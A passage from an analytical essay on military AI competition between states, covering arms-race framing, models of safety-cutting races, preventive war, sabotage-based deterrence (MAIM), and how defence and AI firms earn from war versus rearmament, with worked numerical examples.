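The overlap with civilian technology is also the main reason some people reject the term "arms race". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon like a missile or a tank, and that countries may be racing to adopt it throughout their economies.

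A race of that kind can still have military consequences. Europe's share of the world's manufacturing output rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, according to CNAS. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. A government could therefore reasonably worry about a rival's civilian AI even if no weapon used it yet.

The Pentagon's budget request fits the term "arms race" much better than what Congress has offered. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare office, but the House committee's bill gives that office and the small-drone task force a combined $2.4 billion, about 0.2 percent of the bill's total.

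China's official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $250 billion. Outside estimates of its military spending are generally higher, and the government does not publish a separate total for military AI, so comparing the two countries' spending on AI weapons is mostly guesswork.

Production figures are a little more informative. Charles Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, while the Pentagon's December 2025 plan aimed for 300,000 military drones by 2027. But the Chinese total includes both civilian and military drones, so it is a better measure of what China could build in a war than of what its army has.

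Whether this is an arms competition also depends on what each side is responding to. The Pentagon wants more drones partly because of China, but also because of what it has seen in Ukraine and Iran. CNAS thinks the label alone can do harm, because armed forces that believe they are in a race may cut back on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

### How smaller wars speed up the competition

Wars elsewhere can push great powers to arm even when they are not fighting each other. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge that smaller wars are likely to accelerate military AI competition because these wars show which weapons work and spread those weapons to other countries. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge.

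When states are deciding whether to arm, a weapon's success in someone else's war makes being the only unarmed state look worse. For example, Russia used Iran's Shahed drone against Ukraine, and the United States later copied it.

Fighting also produces data for training military AI. Charles Ferguson reports that Ukrainian companies work directly with front-line units and release new versions of their drones within weeks. He thinks China's lack of recent combat leaves it badly short of such data, and that the data it can get from Russia, Iran and cyber operations is inferior. Access to combat data gives states a reason to help a friendly country at war, largely regardless of who wins.

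Kempkey and colleagues say their estimates concern the direction of the effect, not its size. They also think faster competition might not make great-power war more likely if the new weapons favour defenders. A war that shows everyone how well a weapon works could reduce the disagreement about relative strength that causes wars in Fearon's model.

### Cutting safety to finish first

In the arming game, the only cost of weapons is money, but competitors may also take risks to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI and assumes that a team can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

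Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

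Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut has made its AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when

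s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

If two teams are bitter rivals (enmity e = 1) and the importance of skill relative to risk-taking (μ) is 1, they choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If the two rivals reduced their enmity to 0.5, they would choose full safety and the chance of disaster would fall to zero. Making skill more important (a larger μ) also reduces the danger.

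If the two bitter rivals can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. The leader can see how close its rival is and cuts safety just enough that the rival won't find overtaking worth the risk. When the race is close, this leaves very little safety.

Serious competitors are hard to count. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, but few of these could afford to keep up with the leading American and Chinese companies. The model applies better to some military systems than others. An army gains nothing by being first to deploy a drone that attacks its own troops, and it would probably discover the fault quickly. Hidden faults are more dangerous because competitors can ignore them until after they have won.

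The newer *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. It models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, companies that race make this transition in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, with about a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. If only one company slowed down, most of this benefit would be lost, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

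These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario, then sets the strength of the contest so that companies choose that speed. The model is therefore not evidence that competition is this strong. Gan's policy argument depends less on the exact numbers. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it does not limit their speed, so each still gains as much as before by going faster.

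Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but the teams they describe learn only a rival's score and can still try to beat it. Rival armed forces are unlikely to share every discovery.

### Whether a shared danger stops the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of catastrophe would not stop self-interested states from racing, however large the catastrophe, because it would hurt both sides whoever caused it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) disagree in *Against racing to AGI*. They deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing increases several risks, makes opponents more likely to race and may bring smaller benefits than its supporters expect.

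In the original arming game, the risk of a disaster may or may not stop a state from racing, depending on what its rival does. Suppose a disaster would reduce each state's payoff by 30, and there is a 5 percent chance of one if either or both states race. The expected loss is 1.5. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 2.5 by racing, so it holds back. If B races, A gets 0.5 by racing and −0.5 by holding back, so it races too. A bigger disaster would not change the second decision, because once B races, A faces the same risk whatever it does.

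Suppose instead that each state that races adds 5 percentage points to the risk. A then loses 1.5 by joining the race and gains only 1, so it should hold back even if B races. A's choice therefore depends on how much danger a second competitor adds, as well as on how bad a disaster would be. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But leaders will hold back only if they believe in the danger, and they disagree about it a great deal.

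The United States and China have sent mixed signals about cooperating on AI. Berkowitz reported in September that the White House expected the two countries' new AI dialogue to meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A week later, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026).

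### Preventive war over AI

A state that is losing an arms competition may start a preventive war, because it can't trust its rising rival to share future gains.

Suppose states A and B dispute a province that yields 1 this year and 10 over all later years. If A fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning everything and loses 0.1 by fighting, so war is worth 0.6 × 11 − 0.1, or 6.5. If A waits, its chance of winning falls to 0.5, and it can expect to get about half of the later yield. B can offer A this year's entire yield to keep the peace, but that gives A only 1 + 5, or 6, so A attacks.

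A war would leave B with 4.3, so both sides would do better with an agreement that gave A 6.6 and B 4.4. But A can collect at most 1 this year, so B would have to promise it 5.6 later. By then A will only be strong enough to get 5, and B will have no reason to give it the remaining 0.6.

In general, A attacks if it would lose more from the coming shift than the sum of what B can hand over now and what A would lose by fighting. Here B can hand over an extra 0.4 and A would lose 0.1 by fighting, so A attacks if it would lose more than 0.5 from the shift. If the province yielded only 1 in later years instead of 10, A would lose 0.1 from the same fall in strength and would stay at peace, so small changes in power are dangerous when people expect their effects to last.

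This is why the idea of permanent dominance through AI matters. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the fear that the United States could use powerful AI to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it get its way on everything indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that this is possible, but other governments might risk even nuclear war to prevent it.

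Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, doubts that AGI would end the protection that nuclear weapons give. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker would have to find and destroy almost all its weapons on the first attempt, without having tested the plan on a real enemy. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect them from computer networks or find other ways to deliver them. A perfect defence against nuclear attack would face similar problems.

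Nuclear weapons also make preventive war less attractive. If an attack carries a 5 percent risk of a nuclear exchange in which A would lose 20, war is worth 5.5 instead of 6.5, so A prefers to wait. But if A believes that AI will soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it might expect its chance of winning to fall to 0.1. Waiting would then be worth only 2, and A would attack despite the nuclear risk. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that leaders will act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

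History offers some reassurance. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum post, notes that John von Neumann and Bertrand Russell favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear force, but American leaders did not do it. The post also cites Samuel Huntington's 1958 theory that races to build better weapons lead to war less often than races to build more of them. In a race for better weapons, a new invention can put the trailing state back in front, so falling behind is less frightening. This is reassuring about AI only if leads in AI turn out to be temporary. If AI helps its owner develop better AI, a lead in quality might last longer than any lead in battleships did.

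In the collection's opening essay, Kreps says she thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments don't know how close their rivals are. She suggests a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, also a contributor, thinks speed itself is the problem because it makes companies and countries careless. Although a faster race would give frightened governments less time to attack, they would also have less time to find out that their fears were wrong.

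### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They expect states to sabotage any AI project that seems about to give a rival control over them, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. If every state knows this, each should be deterred from seeking dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

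In the arming game, the threat of sabotage deters a state only if it lowers the expected payoff from racing alone below the 3 the state gets from mutual restraint. If successful sabotage cuts the racer's payoff from 4 to 1, the chance of success must be above one in three. If a rival has an even chance of noticing the project and an even chance of stopping it once noticed, the chance of success is only one in four, and racing alone still has a higher expected payoff than restraint.

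AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on detection. The United States and China can't see each other's AI work well, so they might miss a real bid for dominance or mistake ordinary work for one. False alarms also weaken deterrence. If a state that holds back still has a one-in-four chance of being sabotaged, its expected payoff from restraint is only 2.5, and the chance of stopping a real racer must exceed one in two to deter racing.

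MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a key assumption of deterrence by sabotage, that states can monitor progress towards smarter-than-human AI and interrupt it before such AI is built. Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf show that these buildings are easy to damage. But even with good intelligence, destroying one building may not stop a project that can move to another, and an attack on American or Chinese soil could start the war it was meant to prevent. Wildeford is also sceptical that sabotage would work, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

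Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone recommends it. They see the practical choice as between leaving that situation uncontrolled and adding rules that make it more stable. This is a good argument for agreeing which projects would provoke an attack and for opening some of them to inspection, but a weaker one for relying on the threat of sabotage, because the temptation to attack may be too weak or unreliable to deter anyone.

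The proposal also conflicts with ordinary self-defence. Mueller suggests that a country worried about attacks on its AI projects could harden its facilities, hide them and make them quicker to repair. Each measure would make sabotage less likely to succeed, so two well-protected countries would no longer deter each other. Inspection also has a disadvantage, because rivals in Armstrong and colleagues' model usually take more risks when they can see each other's progress.

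### Reassuring rivals

Patell and Guest consider the opposite approach, in which the United States tries to convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made this easy. They argue that this would serve American interests, because a war with a major power would be terrible for the United States even if it won. During the Cold War, American planners sometimes chose nuclear forces that made the balance more stable over forces better suited to winning a war.

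Costly signals could make such a promise more believable, but AI might make the reward for breaking it enormous. An American president might be embarrassed by breaking a public pledge, but the embarrassment would be small compared with the gains from permanent dominance, and voters might not object if they benefited. An aggressive government could therefore make the same pledge and wait until it was strong enough to break it.

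A sincere promise from one president does not bind the next, and the same president might become more ambitious when domination looks easy. Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten other countries' survival. These would be more convincing than promises, but some depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

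Partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can deliver lasting dominance, a 50 percent chance that, if it can, the United States will get there first, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then threaten the rival's survival. Together, these imply a 10 percent chance of a threat to its survival. If American policy reduces the 40 percent to 20 percent, the overall risk falls to 5 percent, which may be too low to justify a war. The reassurance might also need to last only until the rival catches up.

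Rival states may not distinguish private companies from their government. Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. Patell and Guest propose, among other measures, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. But the Pentagon's reaction when Anthropic insisted on limits to military use gives rivals a reason to doubt that an American government would let a model refuse its orders.

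## What firms earn from war and from rearmament

Two states in an arms competition can both spend heavily and end up no safer, but their suppliers still get paid. A manufacturer is paid the same for a missile whether it is fired in its first week or sits in a depot for twenty years. Some of an arms company's revenue depends on fighting, but the rest depends only on governments thinking they might have to fight, so high revenue is poor evidence that the company benefits from war.

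### Replacement orders and peacetime orders

Armies buy weapons to replace those they use up in a war. Replacing the munitions fired at Iran will bring manufacturers about $29 billion in revenue, based on the Pentagon's costs up to mid-October 2026. A factory already running at full capacity can't fill extra orders this year, so the war mostly lengthens the queue of orders. Rebuilding the stocks could take five years, in which case the revenue would average $5.8 billion a year. If manufacturers keep a tenth of that as profit, they will share $580 million a year.

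Firms earn much more from rearmament. The 100 largest defence companies together took in $700 billion in defence revenue in 2025, up from $629 billion the year before, according to Defense News' *Defense firms soar on ample military spending, testing manufacturing schemes* (2026). The $71 billion increase came before the Iran war and was more than twice the whole replacement bill.

Some of the increase came from the war in Ukraine, which uses up huge amounts of ammunition. *Arms production and military services*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), attributes the previous year's growth to current wars, wider security fears and rising budgets, without dividing the growth between them. But most NATO countries are buying arms for a war they hope to prevent. A 2025 US law also adds $156 billion to the country's defence spending, most of it for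 equipment. Mark Cancian of CSIS told Defense News that this money would take years to reach the companies' accounts.

Use in war can also prove that a product works. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, recently went to Warsaw to sell Maven to the Polish defence ministry, and he could cite American forces' use of it against thousands of targets in Iran. If Poland buys Maven, Palantir may partly owe that peacetime revenue to a war, but no company's accounts separate earnings from war and from peacetime sales.

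Combat doesn't always help arms suppliers. The German arms maker Rheinmetall may never build the ammunition factory it planned in Ukraine, because Ukraine now makes much of its own artillery ammunition. Rivals can also copy a weapon that works, as the United States did with Iran's Shahed drone.

The fear of war also makes investors willing to pay more for shares in defence companies. *IA militare e droni* (Miele, 2026) reports that private investors put more than $48 billion into defence in 2025. A higher valuation helps a company before it delivers anything. A start-up valued at $10 billion can raise $1 billion by selling a tenth of itself, but at a valuation of $5 billion it would have to sell a fifth.

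Helsing, a German company that makes military drones and AI software, has raised about €3 billion. In ZDFheute's *So profitieren Unternehmen vom Rüstungsboom*, Helsing's managing director, Wolfgang Gammel, says he expects demand to continue after a peace in Ukraine because countries will still need deterrence. He has an incentive to tell investors this, but the pattern of spending so far is consistent with it. The defence subsidiary of Heidelberger Druckmaschinen, a maker of printing presses, has started building uncrewed vehicles but is also developing energy systems in case the boom ends.

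### Contract ceilings and money paid

Reports of military AI contracts usually give the ceiling, the most the government could spend, but the amount it has committed to spend can be far smaller.

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). The Pentagon had announced OpenAI's contract a month earlier. According to that announcement, it committed only about $2 million at signing, or 1 percent of the maximum.

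Anduril's contracts are larger. In March 2026 the US Army signed an agreement to buy up to $20 billion of its products and services over as long as ten years. The agreement replaces more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements, so Anduril might have won part of the $20 billion anyway. The first award for the Army's new command system was only 9 percent of that contract's ceiling. Helsing has a similar problem in Germany, where Gammel would like the armed forces to turn their framework contracts into orders.

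The 2026 agreements on classified networks do not even have published ceilings on their value. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but gives no contract values. The agreements open a market to these companies, but outsiders cannot yet tell how much they will sell.

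The news site The Intercept sued the government for paperwork on the July 2025 contracts and published over 400 pages of it in September 2026. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." The possible uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to combat. These prototypes became the basis of the AI tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

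All four contracts also require the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the papers appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the leading AI companies work with the Pentagon.

This closeness may be worth more to the companies than the payments. American law often allows an agency to award a production contract for a successful prototype without a new competition, so the company that built the prototype has an advantage over later entrants. It also learns what the armed forces need. The companies signed these contracts seven months before the Iran war, so the advantage came from rearmament.

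The Pentagon blacked out much of the paperwork, and by September the only classified-network contract The Intercept had received was OpenAI's. The documents are therefore better evidence of how the companies and the military work together than of what the companies earn.

### How much each group depends on armed forces

SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) draws on a longer SIPRI study that divides the military AI industry into traditional arms makers, newer defence firms, large technology companies and makers of general AI models. These groups get very different shares of their income from armed forces, so they also differ greatly in how much they could lose from a major war.

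Suppose a firm earns M a year from armed forces and C from civilian customers, and a war cuts its civilian revenue by a fraction d. Its military revenue then has to rise by a fraction d × C / M to make up the loss. The table applies this formula to five companies, using 2025 revenue and a 20 percent fall in civilian sales.

| Company | Military revenue | Share of total revenue | Rise in military revenue needed to offset the loss |
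|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $72.1 billion | 96% | 0.8% |
| RTX | $46 billion | 52% | 19% |
| Palantir | At most $2.4 billion | At most 54% | At least 17% |
| Alphabet (Google) | Perhaps $1.8 billion at most | Under 0.5% | About 4,500% |
| OpenAI | Perhaps $0.2 billion at most | 1.5% | About 1,300% |

The Alphabet and OpenAI figures are deliberately generous guesses, explained below. The calculation assumes that military and civilian sales are equally profitable. The 20 percent figure is also invented, and a real war would hurt some of these companies much more than others.

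**Traditional arms makers.** Lockheed Martin sells almost nothing to civilians, so it would gain from nearly any increase in military orders. RTX, which makes Patriot systems and Tomahawk missiles, also makes airliner engines and would lose a lot of business if a war stopped people from flying. A war with China would cut both companies off from Chinese minerals and many of the chips they use, which could prevent them from filling orders. Foreign customers would probably keep buying but might have to wait while the United States took the weapons for itself.

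Governments also tax away some of the gains firms make in a large war. During the Second World War, the United States taxed "excess" profits at rates of up to 95 percent. A small war can be better for shareholders than a large one because it brings replacement orders without emergency taxes.

**Newer defence firms.** Palantir had revenue of $4.475 billion in 2025, of which $2.402 billion came from governments, according to a Thai summary of its annual report on the news site HeadTopics. Some of those government customers are health agencies and police forces, so the military share is below 54 percent. Anduril's revenue that year was about $2 billion, nearly all of it from defence. If the Army spent the full $20 billion on its Anduril contract evenly over ten years, the contract would bring in about as much each year as Anduril's total revenue in 2025.

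Both companies are growing fast. Schwarzwälder Bote's *Sipri analysiert Waffenumsätze* (2026) reports that they entered SIPRI's list of the 100 largest arms producers for the first time in December 2026. The 100 companies' combined arms revenues rose 7.7 percent to $766 billion. SIPRI (2025) counts only sales of military goods and services to military customers, so the total excludes Palantir's business software.

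Palantir is already losing foreign customers, even without a major war. Digi24's *Palantir susține că poate salva Europa*, drawing on reporting by The Times, reports that France's domestic intelligence agency is ending a ten-year relationship with the company and that the German government has ruled out using its software in the armed forces. The Swiss army rejected Palantir partly because it feared the American government could use the software as a back door to sensitive data. The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia is replacing Palantir's police software with a product from Celonis, a German company.

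The fear that makes governments rearm can also make them avoid foreign suppliers. Palantir's work for the American military helps it sell to countries that trust the US government but hurts its sales in countries that don't.

Anduril has less civilian business to lose, but a war with China would threaten its supply of motors, magnets and chips. Like Helsing, it has relied on private investors to pay for growth. If a war made those investors nervous, Anduril might have to borrow at high interest just when it needed new factories.

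**Large technology companies.** Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a 2022 Pentagon cloud-computing contract with a ceiling of $9 billion. Even if Google received all of it in five equal payments, each $1.8 billion payment would be less than half a percent of the roughly $400 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2025. A 20 percent fall in Alphabet's other revenue would cost it about $80 billion, more than Lockheed Martin's total defence revenue.

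These companies would struggle to avoid such losses in a war over Taiwan. Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies that design their own chips all depend on a few TSMC plants. About half of Alphabet's revenue comes from outside the United States, and events in the Gulf have already shown how vulnerable data centres are. Existing data centres elsewhere would keep working for a while and might earn more as computing became scarce, but the companies could not replace worn-out chips or keep growing.

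SpaceX belongs to more than one group because it launches military satellites, sells communications through its Starlink network and owns xAI. Investing News Network's *The Biggest US Defense Contractors and ETFs* (2026) ranks it as the most valuable American defence stock, at $1.71 trillion, but that figure covers the whole company, including its non-military business. AI brought in more than half of its $14.58 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Even if paid in full, xAI's Pentagon contract would equal less than 3 percent of that quarter's AI revenue.

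**Makers of general AI models.** OpenAI had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. If the Pentagon had paid the full amount in 2025, it would have made up 1.5 percent of OpenAI's revenue that year, which was about $13 billion. Anthropic had a contract with the same ceiling but has since lost its Pentagon business in a dispute over limits on military use.

These companies most need chips and outside investment. *The State of the AI Market in Wartime* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has announced plans for 26 gigawatts of computing capacity with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Large AI data centres cost $50 billion per gigawatt, so this would come to $1.3 trillion. The full Pentagon contract would pay for 4 megawatts, or less than one six-thousandth of the plan. A war that cut off chips from Taiwan or frightened investors would cost these companies more than any likely military contract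 could bring in.

### Why fear of China may be worth more than contracts

Military contracts are a small part of what the largest AI companies could gain from international rivalry. The think tank Chatham House argues that treating AI as a security race may prolong very high spending on it, because governments will feel pressure to keep the market afloat even if investors begin to doubt the returns.

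If investors believed that the government would not let the four largest cloud companies fail, they might accept a lower return. A return just 0.1 percentage points lower on the roughly $730 billion these companies are investing in 2026 would save them $730 million a year. Each year's saving would nearly equal the combined $800 million ceiling of the four July 2025 contracts.

Nobody has measured such an effect, and it might not exist. Rivalry with China also costs AI companies money. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in 2025 after the American government stopped it from selling one of its chips to Chinese customers. If a government rescued the industry, it could also demand control over the companies or a share of their profits.

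### Diamond companies at the end of Angola's war

Economists often use share prices to estimate what firms earn from war, because company accounts don't show what the firms would have earned without it. A share is worth what investors expect the company to earn. If its price changes on unexpected news of war or peace, the change is an estimate of what the news is worth to the owners.

*Diamonds Are Forever, Wars Are Not* (Guidolin and La Ferrara, 2007) applied this method to diamond companies in Angola, which had been at war for most of the period since 1975. On February 22, 2002, government troops killed Jonas Savimbi, the leader of the rebel movement UNITA, and the two sides signed a ceasefire six weeks later. His death suited the study because it was sudden and investors could see at once that it might end the war.

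They calculated what each company's shares would normally have done on those days, given its past behaviour and the movement of the wider market. The difference between this and what actually happened is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is the share's usual return when the market does not move. If α is 0, β is 1.2 and the market rises by 1 percent, the share should rise by 1.2 percent. If the share falls by 2.8 percent instead, its abnormal return is −4 percent.

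After Savimbi's death, the abnormal returns of companies with diamond concessions in Angola fell by 4 percentage points. His death had no effect on similar diamond companies without concessions there, so a change in diamond prices is an unlikely explanation. Investors apparently thought that peace was bad for companies mining in Angola.

That is surprising, because war made mining dangerous and expensive. Guidolin and La Ferrara suggest that it also kept competitors out. A government fighting for survival may also accept worse terms from mining companies, and licences are easier to hand out in secret during a war. These advantages could outweigh the cost of guards and damaged equipment, at least for companies that were already there.

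None of the companies had to sell weapons to benefit. The closest parallel in AI would be a company that gains because hostility keeps its competitors out of a market. If Western governments refuse to buy Chinese drones or AI models, American and European suppliers face less competition. But distrust between the countries is enough to create that protection, even without a war. The Angolan mines also kept operating during the fighting, while TSMC's plants might have to stop.

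The study covers a few companies in an unusual industry, and it measures investors' beliefs, which can be wrong. It also doesn't show that the companies wanted the war or did anything to prolong it. The 4 percent loss to their shareholders was trivial compared with the benefit of peace to Angolans, after a war that had killed about half a million people.

### What markets do when wars begin

Guidolin and La Ferrara's *The Economic Effects of Violent Conflict* (2010) examined 101 conflicts between 1974 and 2004 and found that national stock markets were more likely to react positively than negatively to the outbreak.

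In *The War Puzzle*, Brune, Hens and colleagues (2015) found that when investors could see a war coming, stock prices tended to fall as it became more likely and then to rise when it began. When a war came as a surprise, prices fell at the outbreak.

Share prices can rise when a war breaks out even if investors would have preferred peace. Suppose a company would be worth 100 in peace, 95 in a short war and 60 in a long one. If investors think there is a 50 percent chance of war, and that a war is equally likely to be short or long, the company is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 95 + 0.25 × 60, or 88.75. If war then begins and the first day's fighting convinces investors that it will be short, the company's value rises to 95, which is still 5 less than it would be worth in peace.

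For the same reason, an arms company's shares can fall during a war that brings it new orders. This may happen if, for example, investors expected $10 billion of orders and the government places only $6 billion.

### Defence and AI shares during the Iran war

Between February 27, 2026, the last trading day before the war, and October 27, Palantir's shares rose 44.9 percent and Nvidia's rose 23 percent. Shares in Northrop Grumman, which builds bombers and missiles, fell 23.9 percent, and shares in L3Harris, which makes military electronics and rocket motors, fell 28.8 percent. Heffernan gives these figures in a commentary for investors and concludes that investors are paying for the software and computing used in war, and that makers of traditional weapons have not shared in the gains.

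This may be true, but the figures are weak evidence for it, because much besides the war happened in those eight months. Nvidia sells most of its chips to civilian customers, so its rise probably had more to do with demand for AI than with Iran. Palantir also sells AI software to businesses. Arms makers faced a Congress that refused to fund much of the Pentagon's planned increase.

The war also raised energy prices, which increases costs for companies that run data centres. Heffernan reports that European gas reached about three times its pre-war price in October. If AI shares rose anyway, the war could have reduced their value by a few percent without the loss being visible in the total.

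Share prices in the defence sector do not move closely together, even among German companies. Between January and early December 2026, Rheinmetall's shares lost 49 percent and those of Renk, which makes gearboxes for tanks, lost 30 percent. Shares in Hensoldt, which makes radars and sensors, gained 25 percent, and those of the submarine builder TKMS 29 percent. All four companies faced the same wars in Ukraine and Iran, and the German parliament approved a record €139.4 billion for the armed forces in 2027.

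*Rüstungsaktien Rheinmetall, Hensoldt, Renk, TKMS* (2026), an analysis on the investor site AktienCheck, attributes the gap mainly to company performance. Rheinmetall cut its forecast twice during the year, while Hensoldt raised its own. The analysis also notes that the shares have fallen several times since the autumn on news of peace talks on Ukraine, but did not rise after recent Russian attacks. Investors already expect a long war, so further attacks do not surprise them, but an end to the war would.

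The falls in share prices on news of peace talks are more comparable to the Angolan evidence than the annual figures are, because they follow particular events. They suggest that investors think German arms makers would lose some business if there were peace in Ukraine. But a one-day fall may reverse the next week, and Germany has already approved its 2027 budget, which doesn't depend on the outcome of the talks.

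A better test of the Iran war's effect on share prices would use the method from Angola. The war began on a Saturday, so the first American trading day was Monday, March 2. Economists could compare Palantir's abnormal return that day with those of software companies that have no military customers, and compare missile makers with other manufacturers. They could repeat the test for the April ceasefire and its collapse in July. If a company's shares did better than expected when fighting began, worse when it stopped and better again when it resumed, war would be a much more convincing explanation than a general boom in AI.

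Even this test would leave out many relevant companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Anduril and SpaceX were all private when the war began, so none had a stock market price.

### Who gains from which kind of conflict

Missile makers gain most clearly from actual fighting, provided the war is limited. They get orders to replace the missiles used, and a war like the one with Iran leaves most of their factories, suppliers and foreign customers untouched. RTX's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 11 percent higher than a year earlier, though its airline business may have contributed. Makers of cheap drones can gain in the same way if armies use up their products quickly, but rivals can more easily copy their products and take their place.

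Palantir probably gains from a limited war too. Fighting does not use up its software, but the Iran war demonstrated that software better than any exercise could. A war over Taiwan would be much riskier for Palantir because it has commercial customers and needs computing power.

For most other defence companies, rearmament is a safer source of income than war. A bomber or submarine takes years to build, so its maker benefits more from a long programme than from a short war. Start-ups such as Helsing need government orders and optimistic investors, and they can have both without a war. The same is mostly true of Anduril, because its largest contracts cover many years of purchases, although a war would increase demand for its drones.

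Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI can gain a little from military contracts and possibly more from the support of governments that see AI as essential to national security. They would gain nothing comparable from a major war. The best outcome for them would be a rivalry with China that stayed tense enough to justify that support but never interrupted the supply of chips from Taiwan.

Nvidia and TSMC are the firms most likely to lose from both war and rearmament. They have lost Chinese customers to export controls, which are part of the same rivalry that drives rearmament, and a war over Taiwan could stop their production altogether. Worldwide demand for AI has so far more than made up for the lost sales, so both companies can still report record revenue. Anthropic has also gained little from rearmament since it lost its Pentagon business, and it needs chips and investors as much as OpenAI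 does.

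## How private gains and government pressure shape policy

Governments decide whether to go to war and how much to spend, so a company's profits from war or rearmament affect policy only if they change what decision-makers believe or what they expect to gain or lose. Governments can also put pressure on companies by punishing those that refuse to sell them what they want.

### Political bias

Suppose a war would bring a country gains worth 50 and cost it 60, so the country would be better off at peace. A leader who takes 10 percent of the gains and bears 5 percent of the costs would still gain 5 and lose 3, for a net gain of 2.

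Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, call this gap political bias. They measure it by dividing the leader's share of the gains by the leader's share of the costs, which gives 2 here. This leader favours any war in which the country's costs are less than twice its gains. A leader with a bias of 1 has the same interests as the country. The leader's gains can include personal glory, a better chance of re-election, or business for friends and for companies tied to the leader. Bias can fall below 1, for example if a leader would lose office after a defeat.

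In Fearon's model, a leader who avoids most of a war's costs still has reason to accept a deal. Jackson and Morelli show that every deal can fail when a leader receives a larger share of a war's gains than of its losses. Suppose two equally strong countries could fight a war in which the winner takes 20 from the loser and each side loses another 2 by fighting. On average, each country would gain 10 and lose 12, leaving it 2 worse off. But if one leader receives 10 percent of the gains and bears 5 percent of the losses, that leader expects to gain 1 and lose 0.6, a net gain of 0.4. To keep the peace, the leader would want the other country to pay 4, because 10 percent of that is also 0.4. The other country expects to lose only 2 by fighting, so it won't pay 4, and the two countries fight.

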